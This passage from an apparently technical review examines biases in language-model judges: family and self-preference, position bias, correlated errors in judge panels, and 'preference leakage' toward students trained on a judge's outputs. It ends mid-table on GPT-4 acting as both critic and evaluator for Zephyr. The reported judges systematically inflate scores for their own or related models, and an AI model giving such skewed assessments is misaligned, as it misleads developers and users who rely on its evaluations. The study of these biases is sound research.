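Awuni and colleagues call the 61% result descriptive, and it does not show that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Similar training data may make the same text predictable to two models and also lead them to judge answers by similar standards. Predictability would then account for the preference in the statistical model without causing it. A judge may also assign high probability to a phrase because it is the right one, so familiarity could partly measure quality. In addition, adding any variable that predicts the verdict to this kind of statistical model can rescale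 the other coefficients, so a percentage fall in one of them is hard to interpret. Awuni and colleagues suggest an experiment that changes how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

### Judges that follow the order

When the order of the answers was swapped, Gemma reversed 78.8% of its verdicts, Yi 53.4%, Llama 47.3% and Qwen 42.1%. Random error alone can't produce rates above 50%, because a judge that picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time, independently, reverses with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q reverses with probability q² + (1 − q)², so Gemma's rate would correspond to picking the first answer about 88% of the time.

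Averaging the two orders stops position bias from favouring either family, but it also removes any family preference in pairs where the verdict reversed with the order, because these all count as ties. The overall effect was 21.1 points in the pairs where the judge kept its verdict. This isn't a better estimate, because the selection depends on the verdicts and gives more weight to consistent judges such as Qwen.

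Differences in how often judges reverse their verdicts can also look like family preference, even in the corrected statistic. A judge that always picked the first answer would give every family a support of 0.5. If the Yi judge did this, Yi would appear to gain 7.9 points, because the other judges give it only 0.421. The actual Yi judge gave it 0.497. It kept its verdict in 46.6% of pairs, so it wasn't ignoring the answers, but part of its apparent preference for Yi could come from being worse at telling good answers from bad. The Qwen judge was the most consistent, and a judge that distinguishes quality more sharply would give Qwen's strong answers more support even if it had no preference for Qwen.

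The results for Gemma and Llama are harder to explain this way. The Gemma judge gave Gemma models more than half of the points, while the other judges gave them less than half. For Llama, a sharper judge would have to widen a lead from 0.009 to 0.042.

### What the choice of panel changes

Awuni and colleagues used a panel with one judge from each model family as the reference. When a panel had a judge from the same family as one of the candidates, 18.5% of pairwise outcomes differed from the reference. Family preference probably doesn't account for all of these changes, because replacing any judge will alter some close results. Removing one family from the reference panel changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes. Using only Gemma judges changed 58.3%, but much of that comes from Gemma's tendency to pick the first answer.

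The average effect of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of an AlpacaEval leaderboard from May 2026, where the median gap was 1.09 points. The two measures are different, so the comparison doesn't show that the leaderboard's order is wrong.

The direction of the effect is better established than its size. The effect was positive in all 72 ways of analysing the data, but it ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Without the Qwen judge, it was 3.7 points. There is also limited evidence that the result applies beyond these four families. When Awuni and colleagues shuffled the family labels, the real matching gave a larger effect than 96.2% of the shuffles (p = 0.038). That is about the lowest p-value possible with four families, since there are only 24 ways to match four judges to four candidates. The experiment also left out closed models, models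 newer than 2024, and tasks such as mathematics and code where a program could check the answers.

### Family preference on human-rated answers

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to account for quality. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families, released in 2023 and 2024, answered 596 prompts and then scored all 5,364 answers. Three trained raters also scored every answer on the same six qualities, including helpfulness, completeness and factual correctness. The researchers then estimated, for judge j,

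score = α + δ_j + β_j × human score + γ_j × own + λ × sibling + η + error.

Here δ_j is the judge's leniency and β_j is how closely its scores follow human scores. "Own" equals 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and "sibling" equals 1 if a different model in its family did. So γ_j measures self-preference and λ measures family preference. The terms α and η adjust for the overall level of scores and differences between the six qualities.

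GPT and Claude judges favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, favoured both of the older Claude models. The effects were small, but so were the differences between models. Most average scores were between 0.9 and 1, and the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about 0.02, similar in size to the judges' self-preference.

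The equation has no term for the model that wrote the answer. If all judges like Claude's answers more than human raters do, a Claude judge will seem to favour its own family just by sharing that preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues partly addressed this by replacing the human ratings with those of language-model judges from a family left out of the analysis. The GPT and Claude judges still favoured their own families. The finding for Llama is roughly in line with the panel experiment, where Llama had the smallest effect.

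### Similar models from different families

Choosing a judge from a different developer may not be enough, because models from different developers can still behave alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by how often two models choose the same answer to multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from their accuracy:

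similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each picks according to the probabilities it assigns. Expected agreement assumes that the models are independent and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For example, if two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.7 on questions with four options, their expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 on the right option plus 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.03 on a wrong one, a total of 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.64, their similarity is (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.25, compared with 0 for independent models.

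Nine judges then marked the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions as correct or wrong, without seeing the right answers. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects the models' accuracy, but after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%.

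The effect may come from shared errors rather than a preference for familiar writing, and models from different developers can share errors too. The correlations include pairs from the same family, so they don't show how strong the effect is between different families. Still, Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of more capable models are more alike, which would make a truly unrelated judge harder to find as models improve.

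Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) show that a judge can also be harder on its own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, they had larger Gemma, Llama and Qwen models compare feedback that smaller models from the same three families wrote on short stories. Their measure is the corrected statistic applied to win rates. Positive figures in the table mean that the judge gave a family a higher win rate than the other two judges did.

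| Judge | Gemma's feedback | Llama's feedback | Qwen's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | +3.80 points | −5.07 | +1.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −4.15 | +2.63 | +1.52 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +0.35 | +2.43 | −2.78 |

The average family preference is only 1.2 points. The Gemma judge rated Llama's feedback 5.07 points lower than the other judges did, which is the largest figure in the table but doesn't involve a judge rating its own family. With so few families, ordinary differences in how judges rate feedback can easily look like family preference or hide it.

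Qwen's result may also depend on how sharply its judge separates good from bad. The untrained Qwen models wrote some of the lowest-ranked feedback in this study, but Qwen's answers were the strongest in the four-family panel. A Qwen judge that simply makes sharper distinctions would lower its family's score in this study and raise it in the four-family panel.

### Whether panels help

Stahl and colleagues used a majority vote of their three judges to limit these biases. *Replacing Judges with Juries* had argued for this approach in 2024. In that paper, researchers at the AI company Cohere combined Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, three inexpensive models from different developers. On difficult Chatbot Arena prompts, the panel's scores for the models it judged had a correlation of 0.917 with the public ranking based on human votes, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4 as the only judge. GPT-4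 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while the human votes placed it fourth.

The researchers also compared the accuracy scores that judges and human annotators gave different models. On one set of questions, each model that also served as a judge got its most favourable score from itself. Across the models, the panel's errors had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. But on one of three simpler question-answering datasets, Haiku alone agreed with the annotators slightly better than the panel did. GPT-4's poor result on another dataset was partly due to the prompt, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725.

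Averaging across judges works well against family preference because only the related judge has the bias. If a related judge adds 5 points to a model's win rate and the other three judges are neutral, the average rises by only 1.25 points. When both models in a comparison have a related judge on the panel, the two biases roughly cancel. A model without a related judge is still at a disadvantage against a model with one. On checklists, a committee of judges from five developers reduced GPT-5's advantage but did not remove it.

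A panel can't average out errors that its judges share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On three datasets, the judges labeled short texts, for example by deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The reference verdict was the majority label of 100 human annotators. On a fourth, RewardBench, they chose the better of two answers.

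Kohli measured how strongly errors were correlated between each pair of judges and converted the average into a number of effective votes. For k judges with an average correlation r, this is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

On MNLI, one of the labelling datasets, the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

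| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Accuracy predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

When all nine judges gave the same label on MNLI, they were also wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges who all agreed would almost never be wrong. Some of these errors may come from unclear questions, since annotators also disagreed about many of the texts. But even on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes.

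The comparison with the best single judge is a little unfair to panels, because finding the best judge requires the correct labels. On MNLI, the nine judges had an average accuracy of 67.5%, so the panel did better than a randomly picked judge would on average. This is consistent with the earlier results in favour of panels.

Using judges from different families did little to make their errors independent. The correlation between judges' errors was only 0.047 higher within families than across them on MNLI, and 0.109 higher on RewardBench. The highest correlation on MNLI was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are from different families. These results don't conflict with the evidence for family preference, because the judges in the labelling tasks weren't scoring other models' writing and so couldn't favour text from their own family.

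Adding more judges doesn't help much either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges provided between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes on the same three kinds of labelling task. Changing the panel's members helped more. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two, which improved accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and made the panel's errors more varied. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. Finding such a panel requires human labels for the task, which developers often use language-model judges to avoid collecting.

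## Preference leakage: judges scoring models trained on their outputs

A panel of judges from different developers can still favour one candidate if a judge on the panel generated that candidate's training data. A rule against same-family judges would let GPT-4o score a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers, because the two models belong to different families. The main evidence on this problem comes from a study that Li and colleagues released in 2025 and presented in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

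### Definition and design

Suppose a teacher wrote the training answers for a student. Judge J is the teacher itself or a relative of it, and judge J′ is unrelated to the teacher but about as good at assessing answers. Li and colleagues define preference leakage as the case where

E[S_J(y | x)] > E[S_J′(y | x)].

Here S_J(y | x) is the score that judge J gives answer y to prompt x, and E is the average over prompts and the student's answers. They attribute the excess to features such as style, format and wording, which the student picked up from its teacher and which don't make an answer better. But the inequality would also hold if J were lenient with every model, or if J correctly saw merits in the student's answers that J′ missed.

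Comparing two students solves the problem of leniency, because a lenient judge is lenient with both. Li and colleagues added a third Mistral-7B student, trained on answers from Llama 3.3 70B, to the GPT-4o and Gemini students described earlier. They then trained three more from Qwen2.5-14B in the same way. The 30,000 prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. They compared students with the same base model in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, using all three teachers to judge every pair.

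### The preference leakage score

In one AlpacaEval 2.0 comparison that illustrates the score, each judge favored its own student. GPT-4o's Mistral student had a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student when GPT-4o was the judge, and 36.8% when Gemini was.

The preference leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both judges, as a percentage of that average. GPT-4o's student has a win rate of 55.1% when GPT-4o judges, which is 9.15 points above its average of 45.95%, or 19.9% of that average. Gemini's student has a win rate of 63.2% when Gemini judges, which is 9.15 points above its average of 54.05%, or 16.9% of that average. The score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%.

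A simpler formula holds when there are no ties. Let d be the gap between the two judges' win rates for one student and a their mean. The teacher's win rate for that student is then d/2 above a. The other student's win rates are 1 minus these, so their mean is 1 − a, and its own teacher is also d/2 above that mean. The score is

½ × [(d/2)/a + (d/2)/(1 − a)] = (d/4)(1/a + 1/(1 − a)).

In the example, d = 0.183 and a = 0.4595, which again gives 0.184. When the contest is even, a = 0.5 and the score equals d. So a score of 18.4% means that the two judges differ by about 18 percentage points on the same student. If both err by the same amount, each adds about nine points, not 18.

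For the same gap, the score is higher when the students are unevenly matched. A gap of 10 points gives a score of 10% if the students are level on average, but 15.6% if one of them wins 80% of the time and 27.8% if it wins 90%. Ties, which occur in Arena-Hard but not in AlpacaEval 2.0, can also raise the score. Suppose each judge gives its own student 50 wins in 100 questions and the other student 30, with 20 ties. The score is 25% if ties count as nothing and 20% if each counts as half a win.

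### Large scores and scores near zero

The results differ sharply between pairs of judges. The table includes a later round in which Li and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Teachers that also judge | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Qwen2.5-14B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-14B, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
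| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 12.2% | 8.6% | 13.0% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 16.5% | 7.1% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −4.4% | −2.6% | 0.0% | 1.7% |

Chance doesn't explain the large scores. When Li and colleagues resampled the Arena-Hard prompts 10,000 times for the first three pairs of judges, both pairs that included Gemini scored clearly above zero for both base models, but the pair of GPT-4o and Llama did not for either model. Leakage also appeared in Chinese, where Qwen3-8B students had an average score of 32.1%, compared with 25.7% in English.

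The exact figures are less dependable. When Li and colleagues reworded the judging prompt, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students rose from 28.7% to 38.7% on Arena-Hard but fell only from 18.4% to 16.5% on AlpacaEval. Three repeated runs with the original prompt differed by little more than a percentage point. The paper also reports the Arena-Hard score for Llama and Gemini with Mistral students as 13.1% in the main results but 7.4% in the significance test.

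### Which judge is wrong?

A high score shows that each judge rates its own student higher than the other judge does on the same answers, but it can't show which judge is wrong. In the AlpacaEval example, if people would split evenly between the two students, GPT-4o overrates its student by 5.1 points and Gemini overrates its own by 13.2. If people would choose GPT-4o's student 55.1% of the time, GPT-4o is right and the whole gap is Gemini's error. The score is 18.4% in both cases.

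A score near zero does not show that the two judges are fair, either. Suppose GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 both favor the layout of GPT-4o's answers and give its student a win rate 10 points too high. Their win rates would agree, so the score would be zero despite the shared bias. The formal definition avoids this problem by comparing the related judge with an unrelated one of similar ability. The experiment instead uses the other teacher as the unrelated judge, although that teacher has its own student in the contest.

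The scores suggest that most of the leakage in the original results comes from Gemini, if we also assume that each judge adds a fixed amount for its own student, whoever the opponent is. The score for a pair is then roughly the sum of the two judges' amounts, so three pairs are enough to solve for three judges. Based on the averages over the two benchmarks, Gemini would add about 20 points for its Mistral student and 24 for its Qwen student. GPT-4o would add about 4 for each, and Llama would subtract 4 and 2.

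The Claude results conflict with this assumption. To match the scores for Mistral students, Claude would have to add 7 points for its student against GPT-4o's and subtract 8 against Gemini's. A judge's preference therefore seems to depend on both styles it is comparing, so shared preferences are a real possibility for GPT-4o and Llama. Llama's scores with Claude are also close to zero.

Li and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human ones on 100 AlpacaEval questions. Three annotators compared the students' answers, with an average agreement of 78.6%, and the majority vote set the human verdict. Measured against these verdicts, Gemini was the most biased towards its students, followed by GPT-4o, and Llama was the least biased. This order matches the rough calculation above. But a win rate near 50% measured on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the comparison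 could detect a bias as large as Gemini's but would probably miss one as small as GPT-4o's.

A better design would use many human labels and several judges that have no student among the models being compared. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, does something similar for self-preference and family preference. It calculates how much more a related judge prefers a model than human annotators do, then subtracts the same excess for six control judges. If everyone sees the same comparisons, the human figure cancels out, so the two excesses are more informative when reported separately. If the control judges also prefer the model more than people do, they share at least some of the related judge's preference.

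### How closely the judge is related to the teacher

Li and colleagues varied the relation between teacher and judge, using the GPT-4o and Gemini pair with Mistral students throughout.

| Relation between teacher and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Teacher learned from the judge, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Teacher learned from the judge, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
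| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

The inheritance results in the second and third rows are the most worrying for anyone trying to avoid leakage. New copies of Mistral learned from the first students' answers. GPT-4o and Gemini then judged these second students, which had never trained on either judge's outputs. The score was still at least four-fifths of the original. It didn't fall when the second round used different prompts, so the second students weren't simply repeating the judges' answers to the first-round prompts.

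Bias can also arise in the reverse case, when a judge learns from the model whose answers it later scores. Developers often build cheap judges by fine-tuning a small open model on verdicts from a teacher model, such as GPT-4. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that such judges favour the teacher's responses regardless of quality. Its proposed remedy is to have a second, smaller model, which has no preference for the teacher's responses, help produce the training data.

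The same-series test kept GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as teachers but used GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges. The score fell to 8.9%, about three-eighths of its original level. Using another model from the same series as judge therefore helped much more here than it seemed to in the medical rankings.

The judges from older series were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Li and colleagues suggest that the low score for these judges reflects differences in architecture and training data, but it may also reflect weaker judging. If a judge decided half of the questions at random, the gap between win rates would halve even if its preferences stayed the same. The definition requires judges of comparable ability, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are not.

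### How much of the training data, and which students

Few developers train a model only on one teacher's answers, so Li and colleagues had the teacher supply 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of a fixed total of 30,000 training examples. The rest were human-written answers in one set of runs and answers from a mixture of other models in another. The leakage score rose with the teacher's share, and they found no share below which leakage clearly disappeared. A developer therefore can't rule out leakage because the judge wrote only a small part of the training data, though a smaller part should cause less leakage.

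Student size had a modest effect, and the trend is not firm. Li and colleagues conclude that smaller students cause more bias, and the Llama 3 results fit this. The average score was 26.8% for the 1-billion-parameter student, 24.5% for the 3-billion and 23.4% for the 8-billion. In the Qwen2.5 family, however, the score rose from 31.1% at 0.5 billion parameters to 35.4% at 3 billion, then was 27.2% at 7 billion and 27.9% at 14 billion. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues associate greater leakage with more powerful students.

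If judges really are more biased towards smaller students, this complicates the familiarity explanation, which predicts more bias towards larger students because they imitate their teachers better. Li and colleagues suggest that small models learn only the features that recur throughout the training data, such as format. Small students may also give poorer answers that differ less in substance, so the judge relies on style in more of the comparisons.

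### Answers, verdicts and examples

The training method mattered much more than size. The 23.6% average comes from supervised fine-tuning. For the DPO runs, the students were first trained on human-written answers. Each teacher then chose the better of two answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and the students were trained on those choices. The average score was 5.2%, with 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval. A third condition put four of the teacher's question-and-answer examples in the student's prompt instead of training the student on the teacher's output, and the score was −2.7%.

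Li and colleagues relate the DPO result to research suggesting that training on pairs causes less memorisation than imitation does. A simpler explanation that also seems likely is that a full answer shows the student its teacher's tone, layout and phrasing over hundreds of tokens, while a verdict only picks one of two existing answers. With verdicts, the student can move towards the teacher's taste only as far as the two answers differ in the relevant way.

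However, *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) found that a biased judge's choices alone can pass unintended traits of the judge to a student, even when a neutral student wrote the answers being judged. The DPO score of 5.2% could therefore plausibly be a small real effect, but it is smaller than the change in one of the fine-tuning scores when the prompt was reworded. The DPO score is also the most relevant figure for RLAIF studies, where the related model gives verdicts and need not write any training answers.

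### Judges don't recognise their students

If judges favoured their student models because they recognised them, they should be able to identify those models' answers. Li and colleagues told each judge that one model had been trained on data the judge produced, then asked it either whether a single answer came from that model or which of two answers did.

| Judge | Accuracy with one answer | Accuracy with two answers |
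|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.0% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 53.2% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 41.8% | 29.8% |

Li and colleagues describe these results as close to random guessing. That is fair for GPT-4o and Gemini in the two-answer test, but Llama's 29.8% is far below the 50% expected from guessing. Llama could evidently tell the answers apart but usually picked the wrong one as its own student's. Earlier work on self-recognition suggests that models pick whichever answer they judge better, so Llama may have done this while tending to prefer the other student's answer. That explanation would also fit the rough calculation in which Llama has no preference for its own students.

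A trained classifier can nonetheless usually tell the students' texts apart. Li and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 80% of the students' answers and had it identify which student wrote each of the rest. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three students. This fits other evidence on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites work by Wadhwa and colleagues, who found that a student's outputs often preserve identifiable traces of its teacher.

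The comparison between BERT and the judges shows that each teacher leaves a consistent mark on its student, though it doesn't test their abilities equally, because BERT had thousands of labelled answers to learn from and the judges had none. A judge could respond to that mark without identifying its source, so poor recognition is evidence against self-recognition as the explanation for this bias, but familiarity could still explain it.

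### Rewriting the students' answers

To find out which features matter, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-8B rewrite the student models' answers before they were judged, with instructions to neutralise style, format or wording while keeping the content. Gemini 1.5 was no longer available, so Gemini 2.0 judged in its place.

| Version of the answers | GPT and Gemini | GPT and Llama | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
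| Original | 17.5% | 2.3% | 18.8% |
| Style neutralised | 9.0% | 3.3% | 14.6% |
| Format neutralised | 9.8% | 1.9% | 14.5% |
| Wording neutralised | 11.2% | 2.4% | 18.2% |

Neutralising style or format nearly halved the preference leakage score for the GPT-Gemini pair and cut it by more than a fifth for the Llama-Gemini pair. Changing the wording cut the GPT-Gemini score by more than a third but had little effect on the Llama-Gemini score, so Li and colleagues' conclusion that wording matters little does not hold for both pairs.

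The three effects can't be separate shares of the bias, since for GPT and Gemini the reductions add up to 22.5 points, more than the original 17.5. A model asked to change an answer's style will also change its wording and layout, and every rewritten answer takes on some of Qwen's manner. Still, rewriting answers under an instruction to keep the content and change the surface removed a large part of the disagreement between judges, which is the study's best evidence that they respond to surface features. The cause of the rest is less clear, particularly for Llama and Gemini, where at least three-quarters of the score remained after every rewrite.

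The results by question type fit the same pattern. GPT-4o sorted the benchmark questions into categories, and leakage was lowest in mathematics and higher in writing and programming. Li and colleagues also sorted the judges' stated reasons, and leakage was lower for completeness than for fairness and responsibility. A definite answer leaves a judge less room for taste, but this explanation fits programming less well, because much of the code that the judges assessed by reading could be tested automatically.

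### Attempts to correct the judge

To test remedies, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 judge existing human-labeled pairs of answers. They measured its error bias, which is how often it chose the target's answer when people preferred the other, minus how often it chose the other answer when people preferred the target's.

| Method | Error bias (points) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 17.8 |
| Instruction to be impartial | 18.3 |
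| Step-by-step reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One correction for all questions | 20.7 |
| Correction that varies with the context | 7.3 |

The two corrections in the last rows adjust the judge's verdicts afterwards. The simpler one estimates a single bias from a held-out set of examples and subtracts it from every verdict, which slightly increased the bias. Contextual calibration estimates the bias from held-out examples similar to each case, and reduced it by almost 60%. The difference suggests that the bias varies a lot between kinds of questions.

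The test may not measure leakage, though. In the main text, Li and colleagues describe pairs in which one answer comes from a student of GPT-4, such as the early open models Vicuna and Alpaca, but in the appendix they describe pairs with one answer by GPT-4 itself and one by a student. If the appendix is right, GPT-4 is related to both answers, and the error bias would mostly reflect how it judges its own answers compared with its student's.

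Noise in the human labels may also account for part of the 17.8 points. The measure is mathematically equivalent to Wataoka and colleagues' gap, which such noise inflates when the target usually gives the better answer. GPT-4 would usually give better answers than Vicuna or Alpaca.

Paraphrasing had no effect here, while rewriting nearly halved the leakage score for GPT and Gemini. The experiments used different judges and answers, and may have measured different biases. Contextual calibration requires knowing which answers come from student models, so nobody outside the developer could apply it when the training data are secret.

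### The leaderboard comparison

Li and colleagues looked for leakage outside controlled experiments by comparing two public rankings. AlpacaEval 2.0 used a preview version of GPT-4 to judge models, while LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) used human votes. For the 41 models on both lists, they subtracted each model's AlpacaEval rank from its LMArena rank, so a positive difference means GPT-4 ranked the model higher than people did.

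The evaluator ranked itself one place higher and three Vicuna models, with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, an average of 1.33 places higher. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that leakage substantially affects real leaderboards, and does so more than self-preference.

The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. An average of 1.33 over three models is a total of only four places, and the self-preference figure it is compared with comes from a single model. The differences must average zero over all 41 models, but individual models can move up or down for many reasons, such as answer length or a different mix of questions. If the differences had a standard deviation of three places, three models picked at random would often average one or two places above or below zero. The Vicuna models also share a name and a training recipe, so they are closer to one example than to three.

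The controlled results give another reason for doubt. Li and colleagues describe Vicuna as distilled from GPT-4 or other GPT models, and the evaluator was a later GPT-4 version, so the teacher and judge were at most members of the same model family. In their controlled experiment, that relation produced leakage scores of 2.8% to 8.9%, which could easily be too small to change a model's rank. They say they chose these models because few developers document which teacher a model learned from, which also makes a larger version of the test difficult.

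### Tests with other models

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested for leakage with much newer judges, using coaching for dental hygiene students as the task. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write 4,000 practice scenarios with feedback, then trained Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored the trained models' feedback on 200 other scenarios, using seven measures such as correctness and safety.

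DeShong and colleagues reasoned that if Claude favours students trained on its text, the scores it gives should rise relative to GPT's as the students train on more of that text. They measured this change on seven measures for each of two students, giving 14 results. Three were clearly in the predicted direction, six were clearly in the opposite direction and five were too uncertain to classify. No measure changed as predicted in both students. On correctness, for example, Claude's scores rose by 0.109 relative to GPT's for the Qwen student, on a scale from 0 to 1, but fell by 0.053 for the Granite student. The researchers concluded that the evidence does not support a bias towards the model that generated the training data.

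This is a useful negative result, but the test could miss a bias like the one Li and colleagues found. Their mixing experiment varied the share of the teacher's answers in the training data. In the dental experiment, even the smallest training set consisted entirely of Claude's answers, so the students may have learned Claude's style from the first 1,000 examples and gained little from further ones. Both judges also used Claude's feedback as the reference for correctness and completeness, which could lead GPT to reward resemblance to Claude as well. The judges also scored one answer at a time, and in the checklist experiments judges showed less self-preference when they did this than when they compared two answers.

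Leakage was also a minor problem in a study of prompts for image generators. *ConceptMix++* (2025) used GPT-4o's judgments to improve the prompts and GPT-4o again to evaluate the resulting images. When InternVL3-8B, an open vision-language model, guided the improvements instead, GPT-4o's evaluations showed nearly identical gains. So the gains did not depend on using the same model in both roles, although this check can't detect a preference that GPT-4o and InternVL3 share. No model in this study was trained on a judge's outputs, which is the condition in which Li and colleagues found the most leakage.

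*Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) uses one judge to supply the training signal for ranking models and a separate judge to evaluate them. A large ranking model trained directly on the first judge's verdicts scored 0.577 with the second judge (a perfect ranking scores 1), while a smaller model that learned from the large one scored 0.771. The paper proposes that the large model had learned quirks of the first judge that the second does not share. The difference in scores might have gone unnoticed without an independent evaluator.

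Some researchers have changed how they choose judges. *CoEval* (2026), a method for ranking models on a user's own task, cites the leakage study and drops any judge from the same vendor as the model it is scoring. This keeps family preference out of the ranking but doesn't deal with leakage, because GPT-4o could still judge a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's outputs. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of very small students, excludes judges from either the student's or the teacher's family. Its three judges come from Google, NVIDIA and Mistral, and they grade against the source article, not the teacher's answer, so that a student gets no credit for imitating its teacher.

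That rule works when researchers train the student themselves and know its teacher. It is harder to apply to a finished model from another company, whose teacher may itself have been trained on the outputs of a judge on the panel. In the inheritance experiment, leakage was almost as strong after that extra step.

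## One model as teacher, critic and evaluator

Researchers who train a model know which judge supplied the training signal and can choose a different one to score the result. In 2023 and 2024, some teams building well-known open models used GPT-4 for both. GPT-4 rated the responses in the preference data, then scored the trained model's answers on MT-Bench or compared them with another model's on AlpacaEval. Any GPT-4 preference unrelated to quality could therefore shape the model and then raise its score.

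### GPT-4's verdicts as training data

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, a large public set of preference data, from GPT-4's scores. They collected 63,967 prompts and, for each one, picked four models at random from a pool of 17 to answer it. GPT-4 read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, giving its reasons.

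The pool of 17 models included GPT-4. Four models answered each prompt, so GPT-4 would have written one of the answers to about 24% of the prompts and then scored that answer alongside the other three. Any self-preference in those scores would enter the labels. A policy trained on these labels also learns partly from GPT-4's own text, so GPT-4 is to some extent its teacher as well as its critic.

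Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, used the labels to train a chatbot from Mistral-7B. They began with supervised fine-tuning on about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they then took the answer with the highest average score as the better one and picked one of the other three at random as the worse one. Finally, they trained the model on these pairs with DPO, which minimises

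−log σ(β × [log(π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x))]).

Here y_w is the better answer to prompt x and y_l is the worse one. The policy gives an answer probability π, and the frozen model from the first stage gives it probability π₀. The constant β, 0.1 in this case, limits how far the policy moves from the frozen model. GPT-4 influences the result only by choosing which answer is y_w and which is y_l.

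If training multiplies the better answer's probability by e⁵ and divides the worse answer's by e⁵, the bracket is 10 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31. For a 300-token answer, a factor of e⁵ is a rise of less than 2% in the probability of each token, so DPO can fit the critic's preferences with small changes spread over the whole text.

### The gain that Zephyr reported

GPT-4 evaluated the answers on both benchmarks. On MT-Bench it rated them from 1 to 10, and on AlpacaEval it compared them with answers from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. An epoch in the table is one pass through the training data.

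| Training of Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
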